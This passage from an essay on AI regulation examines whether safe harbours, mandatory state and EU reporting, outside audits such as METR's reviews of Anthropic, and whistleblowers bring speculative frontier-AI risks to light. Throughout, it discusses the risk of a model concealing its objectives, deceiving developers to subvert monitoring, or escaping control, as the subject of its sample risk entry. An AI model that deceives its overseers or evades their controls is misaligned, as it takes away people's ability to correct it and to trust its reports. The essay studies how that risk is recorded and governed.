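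Plaintiffs' lawyers would object that companies will label everything a hypothesis. An engineer who has seen a model produce deceptive output could write that it "may" do so. Meta's record on privilege suggests that companies stretch any protection they get. The rule partly prevents this, because the label gives no protection if a test had already confirmed the danger, and the test results themselves aren't protected. But a judge would have to decide when a result is clear enough to count as confirmation, and companies would spend a lot of money arguing about it.

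The families would also lose evidence, and in some cases a recorded suspicion is the only proof that managers knowingly risked other people's lives. If the managers assigned an owner, held the reviews and approved the release each time for a bad reason, the families could attack the reason but not quote the suspicion. A legislature could reduce this loss by withdrawing the protection when no careful company could have made the recorded decision. That would make the rule fairer, but it would reduce the predictability that nervous lawyers care about most.

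A sceptical judge could also argue that companies don't need such protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault to strict product liability claims. It doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to avoid creating evidence. That reasoning is persuasive for a defect the company knows about but weaker for one it only suspects, because a company that leaves a suspicion out of its risk register may never learn whether the defect exists.

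The safe harbour rule could not make risk registers complete, even if it worked perfectly. In the invented staff survey, more than half of the vague worries would still be missing from the register if nobody feared a lawsuit.

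## Whether compulsory records and outside audits bring speculative risks to light

Safe harbours try to make candour less risky for companies. Other reformers would require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, report to officials and, in some versions, let outsiders check the work. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell lean towards this approach because they expect companies to suppress evidence of danger unless the law requires them to disclose it.

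The breach investigations show why compulsory records might work. Lawyers could tell investigators not to write a report because no law required one. If a statute had required it, the lawyers would have been telling them to break the law. Compulsion also means that a candid company is not the only one with an embarrassing record, since its rivals have to keep records too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

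### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as versions of one template. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. It must also send officials regular summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and report serious incidents to them.

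| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
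| Protection for staff who report dangers | For staff who work on safety risks | Under the state's general whistleblower law | Yes, with a confidential reporting channel |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Only the state can seek the penalties, so the families in the blackout case could not sue under these laws.

Illinois is the first state to require the audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' self-reports to independent verification. A version of California's SB 53 that State Assembly staff analysed would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

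Much of what developers send stays out of public view. California exempts the risk summaries from its public records law, and New York treats them as confidential. In California, developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted original for five years. A plaintiff can still ask the company for its own copies of these documents during a lawsuit.

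### Whether the sample entry would count

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1bn of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also begins its definition with "foreseeable and material". New York's original bill was narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it covered only harms that were a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. That would have excluded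 almost any speculative risk.

A model that conceals its objectives might one day evade control, so the sample entry concerns the right subject. It is much less clear whether the entry describes a "foreseeable and material" risk. A company lawyer could argue that a risk supported by two ambiguous results is neither. The researcher could reply that published papers make the danger foreseeable, and that nobody can judge whether it is material without a third test. Under this definition, a company therefore has to decide whether a risk qualifies before doing the assessment meant to determine that.

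Two other provisions of California's law come closer to covering the sample entry. A large developer's framework must cover risks from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also report when a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first rule gives the researcher a heading for the entry, but the second wouldn't apply yet because nobody has established that the model deceived anyone.

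The duty to send summaries has a bigger gap. According to CalMatters, a developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a team that suspects a risk but never assesses it has nothing to summarise.

The penalties are also small. In the blackout example with public warnings, writing the entry raised the company's expected legal cost from $1.00m to $1.30m if the accident risk stayed the same. A $1m penalty for leaving the entry out would need a 30% chance of enforcement to offset that $0.30m, and a $3m penalty would need a 10% chance. If the entry prompted work that cut the risk by a fifth, it would add only $0.04m to the expected legal cost, before the cost of the work, and a $1m penalty would need only a 4% chance of enforcement.

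These laws don't directly punish a missing entry. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception helps a researcher who writes "confidence: low" and turns out to be wrong. A company that leaves the risk out may also avoid liability, unless it has promised to log such risks or claimed to have found none.

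The federal government could also replace the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Only Congress can override them directly, which the Senate negotiators want to do in their AI bill. A developer deciding now whether to build a reporting system for Illinois can't be sure the audit requirement will survive until 2028.

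### The risk that Europe's code names

The European Union specifies more directly which risks count. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a term that includes reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health or safety. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

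The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It mentions deception as one possible source of loss of control, so a signatory can't leave out the subject of the sample entry just because it seems too speculative. Signatories must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks.

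For each risk, the company writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate may be qualitative, so the researcher wouldn't have to invent a probability. The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model and normally has independent evaluators examine the model too. It can skip the independent evaluation if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The public may get only a summary.

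This is the best of these rules for speculative risks, but it does more to ensure that a company discusses a type of risk than that it records specific evidence. A company could write a good chapter on loss of control and still summarise two odd test results as "no conclusive evidence of deception". The summary would be true, but it would give an official no reason to ask for a third test.

The maximum fine is much larger than the American penalties. For a company with €50bn in yearly sales, 3% would be €1.5bn. If writing the entry added the equivalent of €0.3m to the company's expected legal costs, a 1 in 5,000 chance of that fine would cancel the gain from leaving the entry out. But officials would be unlikely to impose the maximum for omitting one suspected risk.

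The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines only since 2 August 2026. In an early use of its powers, it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, but it has not yet decided whether leaving out a speculative risk breaks the rules.

### What Meta and TikTok left out

Social media companies have a longer record under another European law, the Digital Services Act. It makes the largest platforms assess systemic risks every year, including risks to children's health, and take effective measures against them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a study for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares the assessments that Meta and TikTok published in November 2025 with internal documents and expert reports from American lawsuits.

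TikTok's assessment presented its screen-time tools as an important protection for young users. The internal documents showed what the company had expected those tools to do. Managers would accept a fall of no more than 5% in the time that groups such as minors and excessive users spent on the app. One internal chart put the heaviest-using tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds at more than 242 minutes a day, so the permitted reduction for someone at that level was

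242 × 5% ≈ 12 minutes

which would still leave almost four hours. Another document doubted that minors had the "executive function" to control their screen time, although TikTok's strategy relied largely on giving them tools to do so.

In the European assessment, TikTok reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords. Chapman and Steinberg point out that this number does not show whether the filters work. TikTok had better measurements but did not include them.

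The findings on Meta were similar. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* describes a more serious internal finding from 2023, that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months. Meta's European reports mention a list of 122 risks, but Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Disinformation* reports finding no such list in them and suggests that Meta may have removed it before publication.

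The comparison has important limits. Plaintiffs chose most of the documents to support their case, and the companies had not yet had a full chance to answer. Some documents were several years older than the assessments or described tools that had since changed. Others covered only American users, whose data a European assessment need not include. The gap is too large and consistent for these problems to explain fully, but they make its exact size uncertain.

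TikTok and Meta had recorded the awkward facts, but compulsion failed when the companies decided what to tell regulators and the public. If they omitted measurements they already had, a frontier developer could even more easily omit a suspicion it had not measured. But a vague worry about AI deception might be less embarrassing to publish than a precise count of children an app had put at risk.

The study was also possible only because plaintiffs could obtain internal records through discovery. Without those records, outsiders would have had little to compare with the compulsory reports. This is a reason to be careful with any safe harbour that hides a risk register from opposing parties rather than only limiting how they can use it in court. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) has since extended the comparison to Snap and YouTube.

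### What METR found at Anthropic

An auditor with inside access can examine a company before anyone sues it. The evaluator METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models.

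Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received from Anthropic, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on what Anthropic's staff had recorded or were willing to say.

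METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a doubling.

The August risk report shows how a speculative judgement can disappear between a private record and a public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

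In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Using figures in the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

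Anthropic's public wording could be defended as its best estimate, but it left out the doubt that mattered most. An outside reviewer found that doubt because somebody at Anthropic had written it down. This is good evidence that audits can catch a company softening its concerns in public, but much weaker evidence that they can find a worry nobody recorded.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a rival could copy whatever had made the research faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

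METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year, when METR reviewed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. How much an outsider can publish seems to depend heavily on the subject.

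The redacted version was still useful. The day after its release, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not joined the project or seen the full text. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have hastened that decision, although the company had already warned investors that it might be close.

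### When the auditor sees less

Some reviews are shallower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal risk report alone. The sample entry would belong in the section under review, which covers models whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. However, a reviewer who reads only the report can criticise its reasoning but cannot find a test result that the report omits.

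Even a limited outside review can catch mistakes in a company's risk reasoning. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no". A release committee makes a similar mistake when it sees no entry in a risk register and assumes that nobody is worried.

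Anthropic volunteered for these reviews, so they provide little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave under a legal order. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice, but auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. A missing entry is hard for these auditors to find because the company supplies both the risk register and most of the evidence for checking it. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

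### How a company can comply without being candid

The lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that investors will compare each new compulsory filing with everything else a company has said. Their main example is Cruise, the driverless-car business of General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had happened. A judge later compared the two accounts and allowed important parts of an investors' lawsuit to proceed.

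Compulsory reporting worked well in this case because it exposed an omission that the company might otherwise have kept hidden. The case also explains why companies will write their reports cautiously. Pao and colleagues recommend sending all statements about AI through a shared review and using the same vocabulary everywhere. They also advise plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because courts can less easily test it against a fixed definition. Much of this is sensible, but a company that applies the same caution to its risk reports will fill them with boilerplate. A sentence such as "Advanced models may behave in unexpected ways" is consistent with every other document, but it gives a colleague no reason to run a third test.

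Narrow definitions also let a company keep a risk out of its records. It can decide that the risk would injure 40 people rather than 51, or that it is not yet material. The Illinois audit may not help much with this. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer has complied with its obligations. If a company promises in its framework to log confirmed threats, an auditor can verify that it logged them all without asking about suspected ones. SB 3444, the failed Illinois liability shield bill, had the same weakness.

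The company can also discuss risks only orally until writing them down would do it no harm. Suppose researchers raise ten worries in a meeting, managers dismiss eight, and the team formally assesses the other two. The state then receives an accurate summary of every assessment, but it doesn't learn about the eight dismissed worries. Compulsory reporting can even encourage this, because writing the wrong word may trigger a duty, as writing "defect" could at General Motors.

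A duty aimed at speculative risks would have to start before anybody decides which worries deserve an assessment. It could require developers to ask safety staff every quarter what worries them, log each answer, and record why they closed any entry. The British hazard log already works roughly like this for dangers that the team considers not credible. Companies would complain about the paperwork, with some justification, because a register full of hasty guesses would make the good ones hard to find.

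### How an auditor could find a missing entry

An auditor can check whether a risk was left out of a register by comparing the register with other places where the same worry would show up.

| Compare the register with | Possible sign of a missing entry | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | The company's own staff have published on concealed objectives, but the register doesn't mention them | The paper concerned a model built for the experiment |
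| Test results | Someone repeated a test twice and gave no reason | The first run crashed |
| Staff interviews | Three researchers describe the same worry | They heard it from one another |
| Public statements | The prospectus warns that models may hide their objectives | The warning covers the whole industry |

The test results are probably the most useful. Researchers seldom pay to repeat an evaluation without a reason, and the computer logs show when they did, even if a lawyer has persuaded them not to write about it. In the blackout case, an auditor who noticed the second run could ask who requested it and what they hoped to learn, and the answer would contain the same information as the sample entry.

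Public statements are easier to check but less specific. If an executive says on a podcast that they are very worried about AI deception, an auditor can ask to see the matching entry in the company's risk record. An auditor could draw many similar questions from Anthropic's prospectus.

With enough interviews, an auditor could even estimate how many worries are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate undiscovered bugs. For a risk register, the formula would be

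total worries ≈ (worries in the register × worries raised in interviews) ÷ worries found in both

Suppose the register lists 60 worries, the auditor's interviews produce 40, and 15 appear in both. The estimated total is (60 × 40) ÷ 15 = 160. About 100 worries would be missing from the register, including 25 that came up in the interviews and 75 that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

The formula assumes that a worry is equally likely to come up in an interview whether or not it is in the register. This is doubtful, because people who are afraid to write a worry down may also be afraid to tell an auditor, in which case the formula would underestimate the number missing. The auditor would also have to decide when two people are describing the same worry. The estimate would be rough, but a regulator could reasonably ask more questions of a company with an estimated 100 missing worries than of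 one with 10.

An outside audit can bring speculative risks to light only if the auditor chooses whom to interview, speaks to them without managers or company lawyers present, and sees the raw test logs. It would also help if somebody other than the company paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's records of how it makes safety decisions as well as its models, and they warn that audits could otherwise become a checkbox exercise.

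### Employees who report what is missing

An employee may know about a missing entry without having to investigate. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

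California's whistleblower protection is poorly suited to speculative risks. It requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A researcher with two ambiguous results might doubt that the danger is either specific or substantial. Reporting is legally safest after a third test has given a clear answer, when the researcher's report adds least to the register. Engineers and product staff outside the safety teams may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

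The employee also needs written evidence. Frances Haugen had copies of Meta's research, so reporters and senators could read what the company had found. If an employee can only recall a conversation about a danger, the company can reply that colleagues considered it and found nothing. Managers who keep a worry out of writing therefore weaken the case of anyone who later objects. Harley Copp was a damaging witness against Ford partly because the crash tests supported his account.

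Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. But leaving a speculative risk out of an internal register may not be a violation, so a researcher would need legal advice before copying documents. Few will take that risk over a couple of odd test results, especially after OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers.

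A report through an internal channel can also create the missing record. Pao and colleagues describe a new Connecticut law that requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all internal reports of catastrophic AI risk, with the names removed. A researcher whose manager had refused to log the sample entry could raise the worry with the board anonymously. The same lawyers warn that investors could later use these summaries to argue that the company knew its public statements were false. A company lawyer might therefore dislike the summary as much as the original entry, but could not lawfully advise the company to leave the report out.
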